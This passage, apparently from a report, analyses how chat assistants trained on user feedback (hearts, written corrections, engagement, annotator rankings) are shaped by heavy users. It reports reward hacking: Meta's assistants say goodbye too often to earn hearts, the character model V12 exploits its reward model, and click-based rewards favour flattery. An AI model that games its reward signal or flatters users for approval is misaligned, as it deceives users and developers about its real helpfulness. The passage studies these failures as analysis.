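If the reward model cannot tell heavy users from light users, it scores responses the same way on every prompt, so the choice of prompts makes no difference. If it can, it correctly learns that heavy users like flattery and light users don't. Reweighting the ratings then changes nothing, and the choice of prompts determines which group's taste the assistant learns to follow. A developer that corrects only the ratings or only the prompts may therefore find that the correction has no effect.

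Real systems adapt only partly to their users. A reward model captures some of the differences between users, and an assistant can flatter in one conversation and be blunt in another. An assistant that adapted perfectly would give heavy and light users the answers each group approves of, so neither group would outweigh the other.

Strong optimisation can turn a modest gap in scores into a large change in behaviour. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the flattering answer or the plain one. Under the formula above, the per-message scores raise the chance of the flattering answer to 55% if β is 1 and to 88% if β is 10. With the per-user scores and a β of 10, it falls to 13%. Halpern and colleagues warn in general terms that training can magnify small errors in how a reward model combines people's views.

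### When the weighting does little harm

Uneven activity distorts an answer's score only if people's approval of that answer varies with how active they are. The difference between the two averages has an exact form:

per-message average − per-user average = Cov(n_u, p_u) / mean of n_u

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when more active people tend to approve more and negative when they tend to approve less. It is zero if everyone agrees, or if people disagree sharply but opinions are split the same way among heavy and light users. Even a distorted score may not change the order of the answers. For example, a heavy user who clicks thumbs-up on everything raises the scores of flattering and plain answers alike.

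The studies described earlier found that heavy and light users ask about different things and, in voice conversations, differ in how emotional their exchanges are. None of them measured whether the two groups approve of different answers to the same request. Such a difference is plausible and would produce the distortion.

Heavy users may also do little harm if they ask about different things than other users do. Someone who spends all day on fan fiction would affect how the reward model scores fan fiction but barely affect how it scores tax questions. There is some support for this, since fiction in WildChat and programming in Copilot both took up a larger share of heavy users' conversations than of other users'.

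However, the separation is unlikely to be complete, because a reward model shares its parameters across topics. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple reward model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The model has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the more numerous ones can make it misrank a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof doesn't show that this happens often. Topics can also affect the scores through the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which the model recognises the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) traces this to large differences in the share of positive ratings between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation.

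Counting every message equally can also be justified. The per-message average is the right estimate of how likely the next reply is to please whoever receives it, because heavy users will receive most of the replies. Heavy users may also have more at stake. If low-income students asked the college assistant many more questions than rich ones, per-message weighting would bring the Pell Grant back into its answers. The per-user average instead measures how well the assistant suits the typical person who uses it. A developer that pools its logs without choosing between the two gets per-message weighting by default.

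### Very active users with unusual tastes

Data from heavy users can also help other people. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2026) uses three standard datasets for recommender systems: visits to places (Gowalla), business reviews (Yelp2018) and book reviews (Amazon-Book). It splits users at the median by activity and again by how popular their chosen items were. The "power-niche" users, who were active and preferred less popular items, made up about a quarter of the people and supplied between 38.5% and 44.5% of the interactions.

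To measure how much each group's data helped, the team trained a recommender on a random fifth of the users, retrained it with extra users from one group, and checked how much better it predicted the original users' held-out choices. Adding power-niche users improved the predictions most in all three datasets. For original users with niche tastes, adding power-niche users helped most in two datasets and second most in the third. The gains on Yelp2018 were small whichever group the team added.

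Active users bring more data per person, which explains part of this. In Gowalla, power-niche users had about four times as many interactions each as light users with niche tastes. But active users with mainstream tastes had nearly as many interactions as power-niche users and helped less, so the kind of data mattered as well as the amount.

The study also compared training that sampled users in proportion to their activity with training that sampled every user equally. It measured recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appeared among the top 20 suggestions. On Gowalla, equal sampling gave higher recall with both recommenders tested (9.8% against 9.1%, and 18.1% against 17.7%). On Amazon-Book, the simpler recommender did better with activity sampling (0.44% against 0.39%). The remaining differences were small. The team's own method, which tunes the weight on activity along with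 the weight on unpopular items, often beat both kinds of sampling.

These findings apply only partly to chat assistants. A recommender of this kind identifies each user and learns a separate profile for them. It can therefore learn from a heavy user's history that people who like one obscure novel often like another, without recommending either to someone who wants cookbooks. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' terms, the user's identity is no longer hidden. A reward model that scores a response the same way for every user lacks this protection.

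Liu and colleagues also count anyone above the median as a "power" user, so their heavy users are a much milder case than the small group who wrote most of WildChat's fiction. And predicting what people will choose next doesn't show whether the choice was good for them. The study does support keeping heavy users' conversations in the training data, where they may cover rare requests that light users seldom make. But it doesn't establish whether heavy users' clicks should also count for more when a developer decides what a good answer is.

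## Training on reactions and written replies

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a Llama model to earn more Love reactions (hearts) and compared it with an ordinary version in a live trial on the company's own users. Other teams have trained models on what people write back when an answer disappoints them. A written reply gives developers more information than a heart, but they have to interpret it before they can train on it.

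### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) change with one factor while others stay fixed. When the share of first-day replies that a user hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share of replies, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

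These effects are small. If 30% of new users normally stayed, an 8% rise in the odds would bring that to 31.6%. A ten-point gap is also very large, since only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The regression doesn't show whether good replies made people stay or people who already liked the product both clicked hearts and came back. It supports treating hearts as a sign of a satisfied user, but it doesn't show that training a model to earn more hearts would keep more people.

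The team then trained the reward model described earlier, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. On 5,000 later conversations it reached an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen hearted reply above a randomly chosen unhearted one 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also had ten earlier versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the versions' average scores and the changes in hearts they had produced in their A/B tests. So the score predicted well how users would react to ordinary changes, although nobody had trained any of the ten versions to maximise it.

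The team knew of two weaknesses in the reward model before using it. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style. It also gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

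They also checked whether a model trained on single clicks can rank two answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of Anthropic's comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting annotators' choices than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But this test was easier than learning from real users, who see one answer and usually don't rate it. The annotators had seen both answers, and every answer kept for training had a label.

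### Adding hearts to the other rewards

The assistant started as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. For each prompt it wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Helpfulness, safety and hearts each had their own reward model and prompts. Han and colleagues separated them partly because hearts conflicted with safety but mostly agreed with helpfulness. They trained three versions of the assistant, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, that differed only in the weight on hearts: 0 (the baseline), 0.1 (moderate) and 0.3 (aggressive).

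In the live A/B test, each of the three versions answered at least a million prompts. The table combines these results with the team's offline measurements.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per message, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
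| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. If Meta did not rescale the scores, the formula given earlier implies that a gap of 0.25 between the baseline's answer and the aggressive version's would lead an annotator to prefer the baseline's about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%. The average loss was therefore modest, though some conversations may have become much worse.

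The most obvious change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Hearts rose somewhat less in the live test.

### Saying goodbye too often

People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The trained assistants learned to say goodbye even when the conversation wasn't ending. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions (such as whether the user needed anything else) as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

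This is reward hacking, since the assistant raised its score by copying something that accompanies satisfaction. Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but judging by their data, the two versions seem to differ in degree. The moderate version used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. In one of their examples comparing the two versions, a user says hello and the moderate version replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

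The habit also makes the main result harder to interpret. Meta measured hearts per message. If the assistant cuts conversations short, farewells make up a larger share of messages, and because farewells attract hearts, the rate can rise even if no additional user is pleased. Hearts per user would be a better measure.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two scores together. A helpfulness model should give a goodbye a high score at the end of a conversation and a low one at the start. They had not yet tried this, and limited the problem by testing several weights and choosing a low one.

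The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users already left the most hearts. If heavy users spend more of their time on these kinds of conversation, training on hearts would change their conversations most and give their reactions the most weight. The voice-mode study described earlier makes this plausible for a minority of heavy users. However, Meta's test did not compare light and heavy users.

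### How certain the gains are

Meta randomly assigned users to versions, but Han and colleagues analysed the results as if each prompt were an independent trial. Their 95% confidence intervals, relative to the baseline rate of 0.1%, are 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one.

Prompts from the same person are not independent. Someone who likes giving hearts may leave dozens, and it is a matter of luck which version that person gets. A million prompts from 50,000 people therefore contain less information than a million prompts from a million people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by a design effect:

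design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the number of prompts per user, if everyone sends the same number, and ρ is the correlation between the same user's reactions to two replies. The confidence interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

The interval for the moderate result reaches zero once the variance grows by only 17%, which happens if each user sends ten prompts and ρ is 0.02. At that correlation, someone who has hearted one reply has about a 2% chance of hearting any other, while the average reply has a 0.1% chance of being hearted. That seems a mild assumption about people who use hearts at all.

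Uneven use widens the intervals further. When some people send many more prompts than others, m is the average of the squared prompt counts divided by the average count, so a few heavy users can raise it a lot. In the invented population from the previous section, where 980 people send one prompt and 20 send a hundred, the average person sends about three prompts but m is 67. With the same ρ of 0.02, the variance is 2.3 times as large and the intervals are about 1.5 times as wide. The interval for the moderate version's gain would then run from −4% to +23%, and the aggressive version's from +14% to +42%.

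The aggressive gain would remain statistically significant until the variance was about nine times as large, so it is probably real, although its size is less certain than it appears. The moderate gain may not be real. The clustering doesn't bias either estimate, and Meta could get valid confidence intervals from the same data by repeatedly resampling whole users instead of single prompts.

### What people write back

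If a user asks how to get from Leeds to York, receives driving directions, and writes, "No, I meant by train," the reply shows both that the answer was wrong and how to fix it.

Such replies are common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat's release of a million conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests within a conversation. In another 26.5%, which the team calls re-attempts with feedback, the user refined the request, clarified it or commented on the answer. Just under 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

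Written replies are biased toward corrections and refinements, which outnumber written praise by 21 to 1. Satisfied users mostly ask something else or leave. Hearts have the opposite bias because they record only approval.

The category of re-attempts with feedback is also broad. It includes a novelist who has changed their mind and asks for the same scene with a different ending, though the first answer may have been fine. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were in this category, which fits the earlier finding that long conversations contain more feedback.

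*WildFeedback* (2024) is a dataset that collects such replies for training. It keeps about 20,000 conversations, roughly 3% of WildChat, in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for a correction or revision, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026). More than half of them contain some form of dissatisfaction.

### Turning a reply into a training signal

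The simplest approach classifies each reply as yes, no or ignore, and the option to ignore matters as much as the other two. Kongsilp, whose customers in another experiment unknowingly thanked an assistant for tasks it had failed, tested this approach in a simulated online shop where customers knew the outcome. A small separate model classified each customer's reaction to determine whether the shopping assistant should learn from that attempt. One version of this model classified warm thanks from a shopper who was giving up as full approval. Three of the five assistants that relied on this version learned from such failures on the first night and almost entirely lost the ability to complete a purchase.

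The next version first checked whether a reaction gave a clear verdict. Tested on recorded reactions, it classified only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer real acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of the five assistants trained with it did nearly as well after two weeks as assistants trained on the true outcomes, but they then declined, and Kongsilp could not establish why. The assistants were very small models that learned from a handful of examples a night, so a single wrong example had far more influence than it would in a large training run. Larger models can misread politeness too. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data classified half of the politely unhappy reactions it had written itself as approval.

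Reducing feedback to a verdict also discards most of what the user said. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become a score of 0.8. They instead train a model to produce an answer that fits a given comment. Once the model is in use, the developer supplies a favourable comment, and the model writes an answer likely to earn it. In their pilot experiments, this matched or beat standard methods that use scores.

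Jin and colleagues have a model use the reply to improve the answer. Given the driving directions and the complaint, the model rewrites the directions for a train journey. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one, as if an annotator had compared them. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The user never sees or approves the rewrite, so the model partly infers the preference.

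To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had a Llama model regenerate the assistant's side. Some complaints in their data may therefore be poor labels for the new answers, because they are about mistakes those answers don't contain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid both labels and rewrites. Their method computes the probability of each token (a word or word fragment) in the original answer twice, once normally and once with the user's next message added to the prompt as a hint about the future. The training signal for token i is

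A_i = log [ P(token i, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(token i, given the conversation alone) ]

If the model gave "drive" a probability of 40% originally and 2% after seeing "No, I meant by train", the signal is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3, so training makes the word less likely. Words whose probability the complaint barely changes, such as "York", get a signal near zero. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a more formal email, and the method penalises "Hey" and "Quick" but leaves most of the text alone.

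When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the signal is close to zero throughout, so changing the subject has little effect. It is occasionally slightly positive, which means the method sometimes treats moving on as mild approval. Kongsilp's final version ignores this signal, which is sensible because a customer may move on after quietly giving up.

### What the trained models gained

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 conversations from *WildFeedback* and, separately, on the same number of randomly chosen conversations from WildChat.

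| Test | Before | *WildFeedback* | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, and without filtering they were smaller still, with a slight loss in maths and coding. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. The gains came from the corrections. When the team trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the answers in the dataset, which came from older OpenAI models, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

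Jin and colleagues report larger gains. They used a language model to judge whether their models' answers to 100 WildChat users, each with at least ten conversations, were better than the original ChatGPT answers. Their starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training on rewrites and 52.0% after. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model to the starting model in 72.6% of the turns they rated.

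Most of this improvement didn't depend on what the users had said. When the team repeated the procedure with new answers written without access to the first answer or the complaint, the model still reached 46.3%. On AlpacaEval, the model started at 20.9 and reached 34.7 without the feedback and 35.2 with it.

Filtering the data mattered much more. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other data they judged low-quality. Without this filtering, the gain on the user-based test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5, and the gain on standard tests fell from 17.7 to 3.3. The reward model had already been trained on other people's preferences, so using it to select users' corrections preserved much of the influence that training on users was meant to take away from annotators.

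In a separate experiment, the team simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions without correcting them. Training on these conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the complaints came from a dataset in which people had checked every step, so the simulated users were probably far more reliable than real ones.

### Is this feedback too noisy?

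*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) draws on feedback in WildChat and LMSYS to test whether the content of a complaint helps more than knowing only that the user was unhappy. Using the content improved results on the short questions in the MTBench test but not on the longer, more complex ones in WildBench.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers measure the benefit. They had a language model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition or leaving out an essential step, and write a user complaint about each error. Two models then revised the answers, with or without the complaint. The complaint raised the share of errors fixed by 9 percentage points for the stronger model, which had also planted the errors, and by about 32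 points for the weaker one.

They also varied how much information the complaint contained. Saying only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, produced about a third as much improvement as explaining the fix.

On 1,000 real complaints, access to the user's words raised the share resolved by the stronger model from 70% to 89%, and by the weaker model from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors, because the language model that judged whether complaints were resolved agreed well with a human checker on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

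Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases where the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not. A strong language model judged which revision was better, or whether they tied. It should have chosen the one that fixed the problem every time, but in real conversations it did so in only 34% of the stronger model's cases and 54% of the weaker model's. The judge tended to favour changes of style, such as better formatting, over corrections of substance. The stronger model was also worse at recognising when a problem had been fixed if it could not fix that problem without help.

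If this is right, the evaluations by Liu, Zhang and Choi and by Jin and colleagues may understate what users' words contribute, because both relied on models to compare answers. The planted errors are convincing evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model fix mistakes it would otherwise miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and didn't train a model, so it remains unclear whether models gain as much from training on real complaints.

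### Whose corrections the model learns

Before running the test on real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed any that reflected a personal preference. In their example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it to be vegan, which is a good reason to change that person's recipe but not everyone's. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to all future users who ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions.

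Even widely shared preferences conflict. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% wanted full, informative answers while 36% wanted short ones. A model trained on everyone's requests to expand or shorten answers will get conflicting feedback, and users who ask more often will have more influence.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their method's signal for a whole answer equals the reward the user would give it, minus a correction term. When a developer pools conversations, each follow-up message provides one training example, so the method in effect weights feedback by message, without any explicit ratings.

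The method can also shift a model quickly. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, judges preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Fast adaptation is useful in a model that serves one person, but in a shared model that learned continuously, it could let a persistent user steer everyone's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish benign signals from hostile ones.

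Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of how useful data from a few heavy users is for training. They trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users who had each contributed a few interactions, and another on the same amount of data from ten users with many conversations each. The model trained on more people's conversations won more comparisons, and its advantage grew as they added data. Because the datasets were the same size, the difference came from who had written the data. But they kept the groups separate, so the result doesn't show how much ten very active users would affect a model trained on everyone's conversations together.

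## Training for engagement

A developer can train a chatbot for engagement, meaning how often and how much people use a product. This trains the chatbot to keep people talking or bring them back, and ignores the opinions of particular replies that people give through hearts and complaints. In an app for company or entertainment, a long conversation is less likely to mean that the chatbot kept failing at a task, so engagement looks like a more natural goal there than in a spreadsheet assistant.

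### Chai's experiment

The companion app Chai tested this approach in 2023. Irvine and colleagues started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, and fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a small reward model on the app's logs. They tried three criteria for labelling a reply as engaging: the user kept talking after it, the user didn't press the button for a different reply, or the user gave it enough stars.

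For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself did not change. Using eight candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 7% but doubled the computing required. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

The most informative test ran for thirty days and compared three reward models with a version that had none, each on a separate group of new users. The table shows each group's results relative to the group with no reward model. Retention means being active on the thirtieth day.

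| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could be due to chance, but the gap between 12.1% and 30.3% probably isn't. Requests for a different reply fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so they don't explain the difference in retention either.

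Irvine and colleagues summarise their work by saying that conversations up to 70% longer translated into retention more than 30% higher. But in the one trial for which they report both measures, the 30% gain in retention came with conversations only 17% longer. These gains are also relative. If 10% of new users normally came back on day 30, a 30% gain would bring that to 13%, but the team does not give the actual rate.

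Heavy users strongly influenced what the reward model learned. The training data had one row for every reply the chatbot sent. Under the simplest labelling rule, the last reply in a conversation counted as a failure and every earlier one as a success. A conversation with ten replies therefore supplied nine successes, and one with a thousand replies supplied 999. Irvine and colleagues excluded conversations of more than 100 messages when they measured average length, but they mention no such limit for the training data.

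### How Meta trains its characters

In *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, Meta described a much larger effort, for a product that lets people create AI characters, share them and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It is separate from the Meta AI assistant that Han and colleagues trained on hearts. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model on Llama 3.1. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and the spring of 2025.

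Meta's stated goal was to raise engagement, but a developer can measure how engaging a model is only after many people have used it for several days. Training requires a score for each reply, so Meta used substitute measures. For the main one, annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. They also marked needless refusals and formulaic replies, and rewrote poor replies. Meta trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the rankings and used the models' scores as the main reward.

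Annotators often disagree about what is engaging. Meta had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair agreed with a random annotator on 60% of test pairs, up from 59% before training. On pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

The rankings also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on earlier batches typically predicted annotators' choices in later ones 55–60% of the time for existing conversations, and 50–55%, close to chance, for conversations that annotators held themselves. Meta kept adding new batches and retraining.

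User signals played a smaller part at Meta, which trained models to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. Meta regarded these signals as noisy even after heavy filtering, and in the end used only the reply and thumbs-up models, as extra scores in rejection sampling. In this step, a model writes several responses to a real user's message, reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example for the next version if its score is high enough. Chai instead chose among candidate responses while the user waited.

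### Breadth and depth

To test a new version, Meta typically gave it to 10% of traffic for a week, kept another 10% on the current version, and compared the two groups on two measures. The first, engagement breadth, is the average share of days on which people used the product:

breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ (1/D) × Σ_d Y_id

Here n is the number of users in the group, D is the number of days, and Y_id is 1 if user i was active on day d and 0 otherwise. A user active on two days out of seven contributes 2/7, however many messages they sent. A user active on all seven days contributes seven times as much as a user active on only one, but nobody can contribute more than 1.

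The second measure, engagement depth, is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all:

depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢ

Sᵢ is user i's total use over the week (Meta's example is messages sent), and Aᵢ is 1 if that total is above zero. Sᵢ has no upper limit, so a few very active people can move the average.

Suppose 1,000 people are active in a week, of whom 980 send 10 messages each and 20 send 490 each. Each group sends 9,800 messages, and depth is 19.6. If the 20 heavy users send 36% more and nobody else changes, depth rises by 18%. Breadth stays the same if those heavy users were already active every day. Depth would also rise by 18% if only the 980 light users sent 36% more. Meta publishes only the averages, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of change produced a gain in depth.

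Depth can also rise because people leave. If 100 of the light users in this example stopped using the product, the average for the remaining 900 people would rise 5% to 20.7 messages, although nobody had sent more. A rise in depth is therefore easier to trust when breadth rises too, and a small group can't easily produce a large rise in breadth.

Meta's statistics are sounder than those in the test of hearts because Meta calculated its margins of error from each user's total. A narrow margin shows that a gain in the average is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how many people contributed to the gain.

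The tests were also short. In Chai's trial, retention gains kept growing through day 30, and a one-week test would miss most of such an effect.

### What the tests found

The table compares each version released after the public launch with the one before it. The last two columns show how often each of two reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Meta trained one on conversations from public users and the other on internal conversations, which contractors, researchers and content specialists held with the characters. Annotators supplied the rankings used to train both.

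| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public-user reward model | Win rate, internal reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.47% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
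| V14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.41% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta says that seven of the eight versions improved on both measures, but by its own figures only six did, because breadth fell slightly with V8 and depth fell with V12. Only four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) gained clearly more than the margin of error on both.

V13 had the largest gain in depth but raised breadth by only 2%. This could mean that it mostly made existing enthusiasts talk more, or that people in general sent more messages but came on the same days as before. V14 is the strongest evidence that a new version brought people back on more days.

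Some of the gains came from new features rather than from training on preferences. V9 let users ask characters for images, and Meta credits this with a 1.7% rise in breadth, which is all of that version's gain. In V10, characters began to send images unprompted, and Meta considers this the main cause of the 2.1% rise. Meta separately tested the choice of training prompts by applying reinforcement learning to the same starting model twice, once with prompts from the newest version's conversations and once with prompts from older versions' conversations. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

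The characters became worse at some other tasks. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the Llama model that Meta started from scored 86.0%, V7 scored 66.6% and V14 scored 55.8%. Scores on the MATH test fell from 68.0% to 50.5% at V7, then partly recovered to 58.7% by V14. These scores matter less for a character than for a general assistant, but they suggest that a company that trained one model for both purposes would face a trade-off.

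V12 was the clearest failure. The reward model trained on public users' conversations scored V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the internal reward model did so only 43.7% of the time. Users sent fewer messages, and breadth did not change. Meta concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of reply that the reward model scored highly but could not evaluate reliably, a form of reward hacking. Annotators had supplied the rankings, so replacing clicks with paid judgments does not remove this risk.

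Afterwards, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and to treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning. Meta says V13 to V15 stayed within the limit, but its figures show a 68.1% win rate for V14, the version with the biggest gain in breadth. V11 had also done well with a win rate of 66.5%. The gap between the reward models distinguishes the failed version more clearly, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. But one failed version is too little evidence to set a reliable threshold for either measure.

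### Why clicks made a poor reward

In a small study, the models that predicted replies and thumbs-ups mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which version of the characters was better. Meta nevertheless kept them out of reinforcement learning. It gives the failure of V12 as one reason, together with four biases:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question, then click once they get a final answer. A model trained on these clicks favours long answers over useful questions.
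- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks, compliments and good-night wishes are common. A model trained on these clicks rewards flattery.
- Some uses attract a larger share of positive ratings than others, which gives the model the shortcut described earlier of recognising the kind of conversation.
- The model gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

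Reinforcement learning of the kind Meta used compares several replies to the same message, so biases from the topic and the earlier mood raise or lower all the scores together and largely cancel out. But the assistant chooses whether to ask a question or say good night, so training can teach it to create the moments when users tend to click. Meta's earlier experiment with hearts produced assistants that said goodbye too often for this reason.

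When a developer compares scores across conversations, topic and mood can affect which replies are selected. Meta's rejection sampling makes this kind of comparison when it keeps only replies that score above a threshold, so a cheerful conversation can raise an ordinary reply's score enough for it to be kept.

A similar problem arose when Meta looked for difficult prompts to train on. It first chose the prompts whose replies had the lowest average scores from the annotators' reward model. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic prompts appeared about four times as often as they should have. This shifted training towards the kinds of conversation that a minority of heavy users may favour, even though Meta did not select prompts by user. Meta then switched to prompts whose candidate replies differed most in score.

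Two of Meta's examples concern thumbs-ups, and none is specific to the model that predicts whether the user will reply. That model likely has a different weakness. Rewarding an assistant when the user replies would encourage it to ask a question every time or to leave an answer unfinished. Meta does not report whether this happened.

### Whose conversations Meta used

Meta has far more conversations than it can train on, so its sampling rules affect how much influence each user has. After removing material that fails its privacy and safety checks, it groups prompts by similarity and drops near-duplicates. It then adjusts the sample so that at least 10% of conversations are first exchanges and no character accounts for more than 3%. It also balances language, region, conversation purpose and length, and prompt quality and difficulty.

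Meta's published list of rules has no cap per user, though Meta may apply one without listing it. None of the listed rules would replace such a cap. The cap per character is too loose to limit one person, since in a sample of a million conversations it would allow 30,000 with a single character. Removing near-duplicates probably limits heavy users more, because the heaviest users in WildChat often repeated almost the same opening prompt. But it would do little to limit someone who has long, varied conversations every day.

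Some of the weight given to heavy users is deliberate. Meta says it monitors conversation length to balance first impressions against "power user retention". When it samples data to match the original traffic, heavy users keep their larger share.

In one test, Meta removed all emojis from the text that its reward model scored, so the assistant could not earn a higher score by using them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Meta attributes this to the assistant copying the style of earlier turns in its training prompts. The reward model may also have favoured cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis. If Meta is right, training on heavy users' long conversations could spread their style to everyone, even if the developer counted each user's ratings equally.

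### Learning from accepted code

Engagement measures how much people use a product, but some products can also record whether the result was useful. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on whether programmers accept its suggestions and keep its edits.

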